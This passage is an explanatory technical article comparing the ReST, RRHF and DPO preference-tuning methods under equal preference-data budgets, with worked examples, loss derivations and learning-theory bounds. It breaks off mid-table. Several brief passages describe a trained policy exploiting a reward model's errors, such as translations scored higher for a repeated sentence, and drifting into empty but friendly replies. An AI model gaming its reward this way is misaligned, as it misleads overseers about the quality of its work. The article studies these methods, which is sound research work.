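# ReST, RRHF and DPO compared under equal preference-data budgets

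## Preference data and what an equal budget means

ReST, RRHF and DPO are methods for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. All three appeared in 2023 as simpler alternatives to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. All three use records of which of two responses a person preferred. These records are expensive because a person has to read both responses, so it makes sense to ask which method gets the most out of a given number of them, how reliably it does so, and how good the resulting model is.

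Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains ReST, RRHF and DPO on the same budget of preference data, though the searches for one were not exhaustive. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, a survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), describes the relative performance of such methods as unclear, particularly when they are not compared under fair conditions. A fair comparison here requires defining an equal budget, because "the same amount of preference data" can mean at least four things.

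### From predicting text to learning preferences

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Researchers call this distribution over responses the *policy*, a word they took from reinforcement learning. Training adjusts the model's parameters and so shifts probability from some responses to others.

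The simplest way to train a language model to give better responses is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the log-probability of good responses that somebody supplies. Writing those responses takes skill, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to produce an expert one. This is the reason for using *preference pairs*, each of which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label marking the better response.

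A pair gives only an ordering. To put a number on a single response, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score $r$. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

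For a reward gap of 1, the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of −7 and −8. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The formula also implies that some labels will favor the lower-scoring response, about 27 in every 100 at a gap of 1.

Training the reward model means choosing parameters that maximize the probability of the labels people gave. Each pair adds a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed label. This loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower.

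A reward model's scores only roughly approximate human judgement. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found in *RRHF* that the public reward model they used scored the human-chosen response higher in 68.49% of test pairs. Disagreement among annotators may explain some of the shortfall, but any model trained on such scores inherits the errors.

In classic RLHF the policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards the high scorers. Without a brake, the policy can drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. So the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the starting policy:

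$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses drawn from the policy, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical. Suppose only two responses are possible, the reference model gives each 50%, and training has moved the policy to 90% and 10%. The divergence is then $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

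PPO is an *online* method: it trains on responses that the policy generates during training. Generating them takes a lot of compute, and PPO normally keeps four networks in memory (the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates expected reward). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that DPO keeps two. An *offline* method fixes its training responses before a phase of updates begins. This avoids sampling during the updates, but training then corrects the policy only on responses already collected, a limit that *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes as structural.

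### What the three methods do

ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) samples many responses from the policy, fine-tunes it on those that score above a threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold or a fresh batch. RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback) collects several responses to each prompt, from any source, and trains the policy to assign higher probabilities to better responses while also imitating the best one. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on labelled pairs, raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, with the reference model as the baseline.

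The terms "online" and "offline" do not clearly separate the three methods. Winata and colleagues classify ReST and RRHF as online and DPO as offline. However, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, describe ReST as a sequence of offline stages, because the dataset stays fixed while the policy trains on it. If "offline" refers to what happens within a phase of updates, all three methods are offline in their standard forms. Between phases, ReST can sample new responses from the policy, which plain DPO never does.

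### One purchase of 10,000 labels, four ways to count it

Suppose a team has paid for 10,000 labelled pairs, one for each of 10,000 prompts.

DPO can train directly on the 10,000 preference labels. ReST needs a scoring function to decide which of the policy's new responses to keep, because the labels cover only the old ones. In the preference setting, it must therefore first use the labels to train a reward model. RRHF can take its rankings from either human labels or a reward model, and Yuan and colleagues use a reward model in their experiments.

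In RRHF's main set-up, each prompt has six responses, two from the dataset and four generated by the starting model. These make 15 possible pairs, and the ranking loss covers every pair whose scores differ. The table applies this set-up to the 10,000 prompts. Its ReST figures are based on 20 new responses per prompt, a number chosen only for illustration, and exclude the original training data that ReST mixes back in.

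| Route | Human labels | Pairs the policy trains on | New responses generated | Responses scored by a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF, labels used directly | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF through a reward model | 10,000 | 150,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| ReST through a reward model | 10,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

Every row has the same label budget, but the rows differ in most other respects. The entry for ReST is zero because its usual loss trains the policy to imitate single responses that passed the filter, and all the comparisons are used to train the reward model.

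The most natural reading of "equal preference data" is an equal number of human labels, since labels are what the team pays annotators for. But two methods with 10,000 labels each can be compared fairly only if they get the same 10,000 pairs, or at least pairs from the same source. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats a fixed labelling budget as something to spread over a pool of candidate pairs, and links the choice of pairs to the quality of the final policy. Some versions of ReST need no preference labels at all. *Beyond Human Data* describes a variant for tasks such as mathematics problems, which filters responses by whether the answer is correct. Results from that variant can show how well filtering works, but not how much ReST gains from a human preference label.

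Matching the number of preference pairs seen in training instead would limit the six-response version of RRHF to 667 prompts, because each prompt yields 15 pairs, for a total of about 10,000. This would handicap RRHF unreasonably, since the 15 pairs from one prompt share six responses and carry much less information than 15 independent human judgements. The count also rises when pairs are repeated, so three passes over 10,000 pairs count as 30,000 even though annotators have provided no new information.

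Gulcehre and colleagues measured their budget by the number of responses generated and scored. In one translation experiment, they report 16 million distinct samples for ReST with one round of generation, 32 million with two rounds, and 24 million for the online reinforcement learning method they compared it with. They describe the online method as having a similar amount of training data to one-round ReST, although by their own figures it had 50% more samples. These counts do not measure how many human judgements went into the reward model.

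A reward model can also score answers to prompts that nobody has labelled. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) accordingly lists the prompts for training the policy as a separate ingredient of PPO, alongside the preference data. ReST and the reward-model version of RRHF can also use unlabelled prompts. Plain DPO cannot, though Winata and colleagues describe iterative versions in which a reward model labels pairs of the policy's own new responses. A test that gives ReST a large sampling budget but limits DPO to its original pairs therefore tests the loss and the extra responses together.

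For RRHF, Yuan and colleagues report four to six hours on eight A100 GPUs for generating the responses and another four to six hours for training, so sampling took about half of the total time. A version that sampled from the policy during training took about 30 hours. The team used an existing reward model, and these figures exclude the compute needed to train it. In a comparison at equal compute, that training would count toward the totals for ReST and for RRHF when it uses a reward model, while the same amount of compute could go toward more training or a larger model for DPO.

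Which count to equalise depends on what is scarce. A team with few annotators and idle GPUs has good reason not to limit how many responses ReST generates, because the method is designed to turn a small set of labels into scores for a large set of responses. Testing which loss makes the best use of each labelled pair requires removing that advantage. For the comparison here, the sensible baseline is to give each method the same labelled pairs and report the sampling budget as well, since a result that gives only one of the two is hard to interpret.

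### Sample efficiency, stability and final quality

*Sample efficiency* here means quality per human label. The best evidence for it is a learning curve that shows how fast quality rises as the training set grows from 1,000 labels to 3,000 and then 10,000. A single comparison at 10,000 labels cannot show whether the weaker method would catch up with twice as many labels or never catch up. The term can mean something else in the original papers. When Gulcehre and colleagues write that ReST improves translation "in a compute and sample-efficient manner", the samples they count are generated translations. ReST could use those efficiently and labels inefficiently, or the reverse.

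*Stability* covers three kinds of variation. One is the spread between runs that differ only in their random seed. Yuan and colleagues trained one RRHF configuration three times and got average rewards of −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. That range of 0.04 is narrow, though it comes from only three runs, and it helps put their other results in scale. For example, a second way of sampling responses scored −0.96, which is 0.07 above the three-run average of −1.03.

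Stability also covers sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate, DPO's $\beta$ or ReST's thresholds. Comparisons most easily go wrong here, since a method may look weak just because it had the wrong learning rate. Winata and colleagues warn that trying many configurations takes a lot of resources and that researchers who propose a new method may leave the baseline poorly tuned.

Finally, results can vary with training time, since quality may peak and then fall. The RRHF runs reached their highest average reward in the third and final pass over the data, so the effect of a fourth pass is unknown.

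*Final quality* is how good the responses are at the end, and its measurement depends on the judge. The easiest judge to use is a reward model, often the same one that guided the training, but it favours any method that has learned to exploit its mistakes. DPO never trains against a separate reward model, so scoring all three methods with the one that ReST and RRHF used would favour those two. A second language model can judge instead, but Winata and colleagues list known biases in such judges, which may favour longer responses, responses in a certain position, and output from their own model family.

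Human ratings come closest to a fair standard, but they do not always match the reward model's scores. Gulcehre and colleagues had people score translations from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised baseline, but the human scores ranked the versions differently from the reward model. A single round of generation got the highest human scores, even though the reward kept rising with further rounds.

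## How ReST, RRHF and DPO learn from the same responses

ReST, RRHF and DPO change a policy in different ways even when they start from identical responses and scores. Suppose a model produces four responses to one prompt, and a reward model scores each from 0 to 1.

| Response | Reward | Length in tokens | Log-probability | Log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | −12 | −1.2 |
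| B | 0.75 | 20 | −20 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.4 | 10 | −8 | −0.8 |
| D | 0.1 | 20 | −30 | −1.5 |

The logarithms are natural, so a difference of 1 between two log-probabilities means a factor of about 2.7 between the probabilities. The model gives C, a mediocre response, a probability of $e^{-8}$, about 55 times the $e^{-12}$ it gives A, the best of the four, and training should make A more probable than C.

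### ReST: sampling, filtering and imitating

ReST needs an initial policy, which comes from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a dataset of prompts and responses. Training then alternates between two kinds of step that Gulcehre and colleagues call Grow and Improve:

1. In a Grow step, the policy generates many responses to each prompt. The developer adds them to the original dataset and scores the whole pool with the reward model.
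2. In an Improve step, the developer picks a threshold, drops every response that does not score above it, and fine-tunes the policy on the rest until its reward on held-out prompts stops rising.
3. Further Improve steps use the same pool with higher thresholds.
4. The improved policy generates a new pool in the next Grow step.

Each Improve step minimises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[F(x,y;\tau)\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\big],\qquad F(x,y;\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } R(x,y)>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

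Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the pool, $R$ is the reward model's score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is normally the SFT loss, $-\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, but losses from offline reinforcement learning also fit the formula.

At a threshold of 0.7, A and B pass the filter. Their losses are 12 and 20, and training raises the probability of both. C and D have a filter value of zero, so they don't affect training, and neither does the fact that D is much worse than C. At a threshold of 0.8, only A passes. The average reward is 0.54 for all four responses, 0.825 for A and B, and 0.9 for A alone.

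ReST relies on this rise in the average. Gulcehre and colleagues require the first threshold to exceed the average reward of the pool, and they argue that a policy trained on the responses that pass must then have a higher average reward than the previous policy. The argument holds if the policy learns to reproduce those responses accurately and the mix of prompts stays the same. A single threshold for all prompts can change the mix, because most of the responses that pass may come from easy prompts and none from hard ones.

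One remedy is to give each prompt its own threshold, placed somewhere between the average and the highest score of its responses:

$$\tau_\gamma(x)=\gamma\,V_{\max}(x)+(1-\gamma)\,V_{\text{mean}}(x)$$

The four responses have an average of 0.5375 and a maximum of 0.9. Setting $\gamma=0.5$ gives a threshold of about 0.72, which keeps A and B, and $\gamma=0.75$ gives about 0.81, which keeps only A. Gulcehre and colleagues tried this rule and a similar one based on percentiles, but their main experiments used the global thresholds 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, skipping the lowest values when they wanted fewer steps. Each increase in the threshold leaves fewer responses, and language models overfit small datasets quickly, so they lowered the learning rate at every step.

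The original data stays in the mix to keep the policy from drifting, but it has to pass the filter too. If the dataset also held a human-written response to this prompt with a score of 0.65, that response would drop out at the 0.7 threshold along with C and D. The gradient shows the two sources side by side:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta'}}\big[F\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[F\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

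Here $\lambda$ is the share of generated responses in the pool, $\theta'$ are the policy's parameters at the last Grow step, and $p$ is the distribution of the original responses. Right after a Grow step, $\theta$ equals $\theta'$, so the generated responses are on-policy samples. The $\lambda$ term then resembles an online reinforcement learning update with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Each further Improve step changes the policy but reuses the same samples.

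The next Grow step would replace A, B, C and D with new responses from a policy that had already learned from A and B. Some of these might score above 0.9, so ReST can in principle improve on the best response in its first pool. Because this requires another round of generation, several Improve steps share each pool. In their translation experiments, Gulcehre and colleagues generated between 25 and 1,000 candidates per source sentence, depending on the dataset, and stored the scores so that later steps could reuse them.

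Several other methods follow the same pattern with fewer steps. Gulcehre and colleagues describe RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), also from 2023, as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile of the current rewards.

### RRHF: ranking responses by average log-probability

RRHF keeps the bad responses and uses them as comparisons. It needs a score for each response under the policy itself, and for this Yuan and colleagues take the average log-probability per token:

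$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t\ln\pi(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. The values for the four responses are in the last column of the table above. A ranking loss then compares the order of these values with the order of the rewards:

$$L_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)$$

Each term in RRHF's ranking loss compares a worse response $i$ with a better response $j$. The term is zero if the policy gives $j$ the higher average log-probability per token, and otherwise it equals the gap between the two averages.

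The four responses make six pairs. B scores lower than A but has a higher average log-probability, which adds 0.2 to the ranking loss. C adds 0.4 when compared with A and 0.2 when compared with B. The three pairs that contain D add nothing because D already has the lowest average log-probability. The total ranking loss is 0.8.

RRHF adds an SFT loss on the response with the highest reward, $L_{\text{ft}}=-\sum_t\ln\pi(y_{\text{best},t}\mid x,\,y_{\text{best},<t})$. For A this is 12, and the total loss is 12.8. With only one response per prompt, there would be no pairs to rank and RRHF would reduce to supervised fine-tuning.

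How strongly each part of the loss affects training depends on its gradient, not its value. Raising A's log-probability by 1 lowers the imitation term by 1. It also raises A's average by 0.1, which lowers the ranking loss by 0.2 because A is behind in two comparisons. Imitation therefore provides five-sixths of the gradient for A. Lowering C's log-probability by 1 also reduces the ranking loss by 0.2. B's net gradient is zero because it is the worse response in one comparison and the better one in another, and the two effects cancel.

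The balance between the two losses depends on whether the imitation term is summed or averaged over tokens. The published formula sums it. If an implementation averaged it instead, the term would be 1.2 rather than 12, and it would push A half as hard as the ranking loss does. Yuan and colleagues add the two losses without weights and report that multiplying the ranking loss by 10 or 100 gave worse results in preliminary experiments.

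Dividing by length also changes which pairs count as errors. A's total log-probability is already higher than B's, −12 to −20, mostly because A is half as long. Using totals would remove the A–B pair from the loss and raise the B–C pair's contribution from 0.2 to 12. Averaging avoids this bias towards short responses, but the policy generates responses according to their total probability. If C fell to −1.1 per token, the B–C pair would be in the right order and would no longer contribute to the ranking loss. C's total would then be −11 against B's −20, so the policy would still be about 8,100 times as likely to produce C as B.

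The ranking loss also has no margin, so it is zero as soon as the order is right, however close the values are. Once all six pairs are in order, RRHF only trains the model to imitate A. Yuan and colleagues took the ranking loss from earlier work on text summarisation, which required a wider gap between responses that were further apart in the ranking. They left out the margin because results were good without it and it would have been another setting to tune.

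### DPO: from the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the KL-penalised objective of classic RLHF. They use that objective's known exact solution to remove the reward from the training formula.

For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise the average of $r(x,y)-\beta\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the policy. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation:

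$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now consider the following distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, rescales the results so that they add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the minimisation leaves

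$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)-\ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so training can only affect the KL term. That term reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

With $\beta=0.1$ and the rewards in the example, the exponential factors are about 8,100 for A, 1,800 for B, 55 for C and 2.7 for D. C is 55 times as probable as A under the reference model, but A's exponential factor is 148 times C's, so A is about 2.7 times as probable as C under the optimal policy.

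Calculating $\pi^*$ directly is impractical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ responses of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

In the Bradley-Terry formula only the gap between two rewards counts, and both contain the same $\beta\ln Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of a preference label in terms of two language models, with no separate reward model. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and the shared term dropped, the score of a response is

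$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat r_\theta$ the implicit reward. They prove that the substitution does not narrow the range of preferences the loss can express, because any reward function has an equivalent of this form as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

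DPO's derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the policy can be any distribution and people's labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A real network trained on a limited number of pairs does not reach this optimum exactly with either method, so the two can produce different policies.

Suppose an annotator compares A with C and prefers A. At the start of training the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. The starting loss is the same for any pair and any value of $\beta$. It doesn't matter that C began 55 times as probable as A, because DPO's implicit rewards depend only on changes from the reference model.

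If training raises A's log-probability by 2 and lowers C's by 3, the gap between them changes by 5 in A's favour. Multiplying by $\beta=0.1$ gives 0.5, and the loss falls to $-\ln\sigma(0.5)=0.474$. The loss is also 0.474 if A's log-probability falls by 2 and C's falls by 7. A's log-probability ends at −10 in the first case and −14 in the second, so A is 55 times as probable in the first. Likelihood displacement is the term for a fall in the preferred response's probability during this kind of training.

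The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket raises the preferred response and lowers the other by equal amounts. The $\sigma$ factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.38 once the gap has changed by 5 in A's favour, and would rise to 0.62 if it had changed by 5 in the wrong direction. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore influence training the most.

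The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, since its probabilities never change. Without the weight, nothing would stop training from lowering the log-probability of C indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tested a loss without such a weight, known as unlikelihood training, and the resulting model responded to summarisation prompts with text that was mostly the word "when".

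DPO can also learn from rankings of more than two responses. It treats the ranking A, B, C, D as a series of choices: A from all four, B from the remaining three, and C from the last two. All the implicit rewards are equal at the start of training, so the ranking has a probability of $\tfrac14\times\tfrac13\times\tfrac12=\tfrac1{24}$ and a loss of 3.18. The developer can also split the ranking into its six pairs and apply the ordinary pairwise loss to each.

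### Which responses the gradient reaches

The following table, calculated from the formulas, shows how strongly the first update directly pushes each response's log-probability up (positive) or down (negative). The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the methods use different learning rates. All DPO rows use $\beta=0.1$.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
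| ReST, threshold 0.7 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| ReST, threshold 0.8 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RRHF | +1.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| DPO, A preferred to C | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| DPO, all six pairs | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| DPO, full ranking | +0.075 | +0.042 | −0.008 | −0.108 |

The probability of a response with a zero can still change, because all responses share the same network parameters. Raising A, for example, can also raise a response with similar wording. RRHF and DPO lower C directly. Under ReST, C loses probability only as a side effect, because probabilities have to add up to one, and it may gain some if it resembles A.

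The pushes in each DPO row add up to zero, so the loss controls the gaps between the responses' log-probabilities but not their overall level. The pushes from ReST and RRHF add up to a positive number because both methods include an imitation term. That term directly raises the probability of at least one good response in RRHF, and of several in ReST when the threshold is at the low end of its range.

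RRHF leaves D alone because D already has the lowest average log-probability. When DPO gets all six pairs or the full ranking, it lowers D's log-probability more than any other response's, even though the starting model would generate D only about once in ten trillion attempts. Making D even less likely is useless for this prompt, but it could help if D has a fault, such as a false claim, that also appears in responses the policy is more likely to give.

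### How much the size of a reward gap matters

None of the three losses uses the reward gap directly. ReST uses only which side of the threshold a reward is on. In the example, raising B's reward from 0.75 to 0.79 changes nothing at either threshold, but raising it to 0.81 brings B back into the training set at the 0.8 threshold. RRHF uses only the order of the rewards, so any score for B between 0.4 and 0.9 gives the same result. DPO uses only the label. Yuan and colleagues consider ignoring the gap an advantage because they think comparisons are easier to learn from than absolute scores.

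Adding 0.5 to all four rewards keeps their order the same, so RRHF and DPO give the same updates as before. In ReST, however, C's score is now 0.9, which passes both thresholds. A reward model trained on preference pairs could easily have such a shift, because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. The labels therefore don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another, and a global threshold relies on that comparison. Thresholds set separately for each prompt avoid the problem, so they are safer when ReST's reward model is trained on pairwise labels.

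The size of the reward gap can still influence DPO through label frequencies. If the rewards follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 0.5 between A and C means that about 62% of annotators would prefer A to C. With many labels in this proportion, the average DPO loss is lowest when the log-probability gap has changed by $0.5/\beta$, or 5, in A's favour, as in the optimal policy. With a single label for A, the loss keeps falling as the log-probability gap widens. Most datasets have one label per pair, so DPO has to learn label frequencies from many similar pairs.

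RRHF's ranking loss handles the same disagreement differently. If 62 labels favour A and 38 favour C, the loss is lowest when both responses have the same average log-probability, because any lead for A adds to the loss on the 38 labels and any lead for C adds to the loss on the 62. Only the imitation term then separates them, since it trains on A in 62 cases and on C in 38. This applies when RRHF uses human labels directly. A reward model replaces the conflicting labels with one score per response, which gives RRHF a consistent order to learn.

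ReST and DPO also have different targets when data is plentiful. Gulcehre and colleagues show that an Improve step with the SFT loss fits the policy to the distribution of the pool after the filter has removed everything at or below the threshold. The remaining responses keep their relative frequencies, so at a threshold of 0.7 the target favours A over B no more than the pool did. DPO's target multiplies the odds of A over B by 4.5 at $\beta=0.1$. ReST can only separate A from B by raising the threshold above 0.75, which removes B altogether.

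### What limits drift from the starting model

In DPO, the limit comes from $\beta$ and the reference model. The loss has no separate KL penalty, so the constraint is implicit and acts through the gradient weight. For a pair with one fixed label, this weight falls to 0.01 when the log-probability gap has changed by about $4.6/\beta$. That is 46 at $\beta=0.1$ but only 9 at $\beta=0.5$, so the two responses stop moving apart much sooner with a larger $\beta$. However, this limits only the gap between two responses in the training data. The weight stays the same if both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, and the probability they lose goes to responses that may not appear in the dataset at all.

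RRHF has no reference model and no KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues argue that the penalty is unnecessary because the model generates its training responses before training begins. This keeps the examples close to what the starting model would write, but it doesn't limit how far the policy moves towards them. The imitation term keeps raising the probability of A until it is close to 1, so in effect the number of passes over the data and the learning rate set the limit. Yuan and colleagues' online variant supports this reading. When it sampled from the policy during training, the model drifted into friendly but empty replies until they added a KL penalty and, with it, a reference model.

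With the SFT loss, ReST has no KL penalty either. It relies on the original data in the mix, on the falling learning rate, and on stopping when the held-out reward stops rising. As the threshold rises, the filter removes more of the original data, so that data constrains the policy less in the later Improve steps, when the policy has already moved furthest. The stopping rule depends on the reward model, so it will not detect a policy that has begun to exploit that model's errors. Gulcehre and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes scored a translation higher when a sentence appeared twice.

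### Memory and settings

| | ReST | RRHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use during policy updates | Policy | Policy | Policy and reference model |
| Models in use at other times | Reward model, for scoring pools and checking held-out reward | Reward model, unless people rank the responses | None |
| Main settings | Thresholds, number of Grow and Improve steps, responses per prompt, sampling temperature, learning rate at each step | Source and number of responses, learning rate, passes over the data | $\beta$, choice of reference model, learning rate, passes over the data |

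The methods differ less in memory use than you would expect from the number of models each one needs. Yuan and colleagues count one or two models for RRHF. The second is a reward model, which has to stay loaded if sampling continues during training. But RRHF needs all the responses to a prompt at once to compare them. With six responses per prompt, the team could fit only one prompt on each GPU at a time, and accumulated gradients over eight steps on eight GPUs to reach a batch of 64 prompts. DPO compares only two responses at a time. Its reference model never changes, so a developer can also calculate the reference log-probabilities once, store them and train with only the policy in memory.

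The settings are harder to compare, because each team describes its own method as easy to tune. Gulcehre and colleagues write that ReST has few settings, but they found that the best number of Improve steps depended on the dataset and that the threshold schedule strongly affected the results. They used five Improve steps on one translation dataset, four on another and two on a third. Testing a different schedule means repeating a series of fine-tuning runs, though every run can reuse the stored pool and its scores.

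RRHF has the fewest settings in its loss, with no $\beta$, margin or threshold. Yuan and colleagues report that it trains well with the same settings as supervised fine-tuning. A developer mainly has to choose where the responses come from. This choice matters a great deal because the imitation term trains the model to copy the best response in the set, even when that response is poor.

For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 on film reviews. For summarisation they used 0.5, which they say they did not meaningfully tune. Their default elsewhere was 0.1, which is still the default listed in the documentation of Swift, a library for training language models. Their learning rate was $10^{-6}$, a twentieth of the rate Yuan and colleagues used for RRHF, so using one method's learning rate for the other would put the second method at a disadvantage.

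DPO also needs a reference model, ideally the one that generated the responses in the dataset. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred responses, then use the fine-tuned model as both the reference model and the initial policy. The Swift documentation recommends the same preparation. After this fine-tuning, DPO learns from each preferred response a second time by comparison, whereas RRHF combines imitation and comparison in a single stage. Anyone comparing the two methods at an equal label budget therefore has to state whether DPO included the fine-tuning stage and whether RRHF started from the same fine-tuned model.

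## What statistical theory predicts about data needs

Learning theorists study data needs by proving bounds on how far a policy can be from the best one after training on $n$ labelled pairs. Several of these bounds apply directly to DPO. For ReST and RRHF, the theory mostly covers the reward model, and much of the rest follows from a short calculation about picking the best of several samples.

### Training a reward model first, or the policy directly

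*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with classic two-stage RLHF, which trains a reward model first. The setting is far simpler than a language model, with finitely many prompts and responses and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The true reward lies between 0 and 1 and is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response. The policy's log-probabilities are, up to normalisation, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features. The analysis assumes that every optimisation succeeds perfectly, so errors come only from having too few pairs.

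The quantity of interest is the gap between the average true reward of the best possible policy and that of the trained one. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the effect of the KL penalty, this gap is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\ \text{ with a reward model,}\qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\ \text{ with DPO.}$$

Quadrupling the number of pairs halves the first gap and quarters the second. With a fixed $\beta$, DPO therefore eventually has the smaller gap, though this can take a lot of data. If both routes have $d$ features, the gaps are equal at $n=d/\beta^2$, which is 100 pairs per feature at $\beta=0.1$.

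The KL penalty can leave part of the gap open however many pairs there are, because a fixed $\beta$ ties the policy to the reference model. On the two-stage route, the developer can shrink $\beta$ towards zero without adding statistical error, but DPO's gap grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The best compromise for DPO is a $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its gap of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$. Both gaps then shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, and the route with fewer features has the smaller gap. With 100 reward features, 1,000 policy features and 10,000 pairs, the gap is about 0.1 with a reward model and 0.32 with DPO. DPO would need 100,000 pairs to reach 0.1.

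DPO has the advantage when the reward model cannot express the true reward. If the reward model's best possible fit is off by up to $\epsilon$, this can add $2\epsilon$ to the gap, and collecting more labels does not remove it. The corresponding term for DPO shrinks with $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ makes it vanish as the data grows.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison beyond linear models in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They began with unlimited labels, where the comparison depends only on what each network can represent.

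| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
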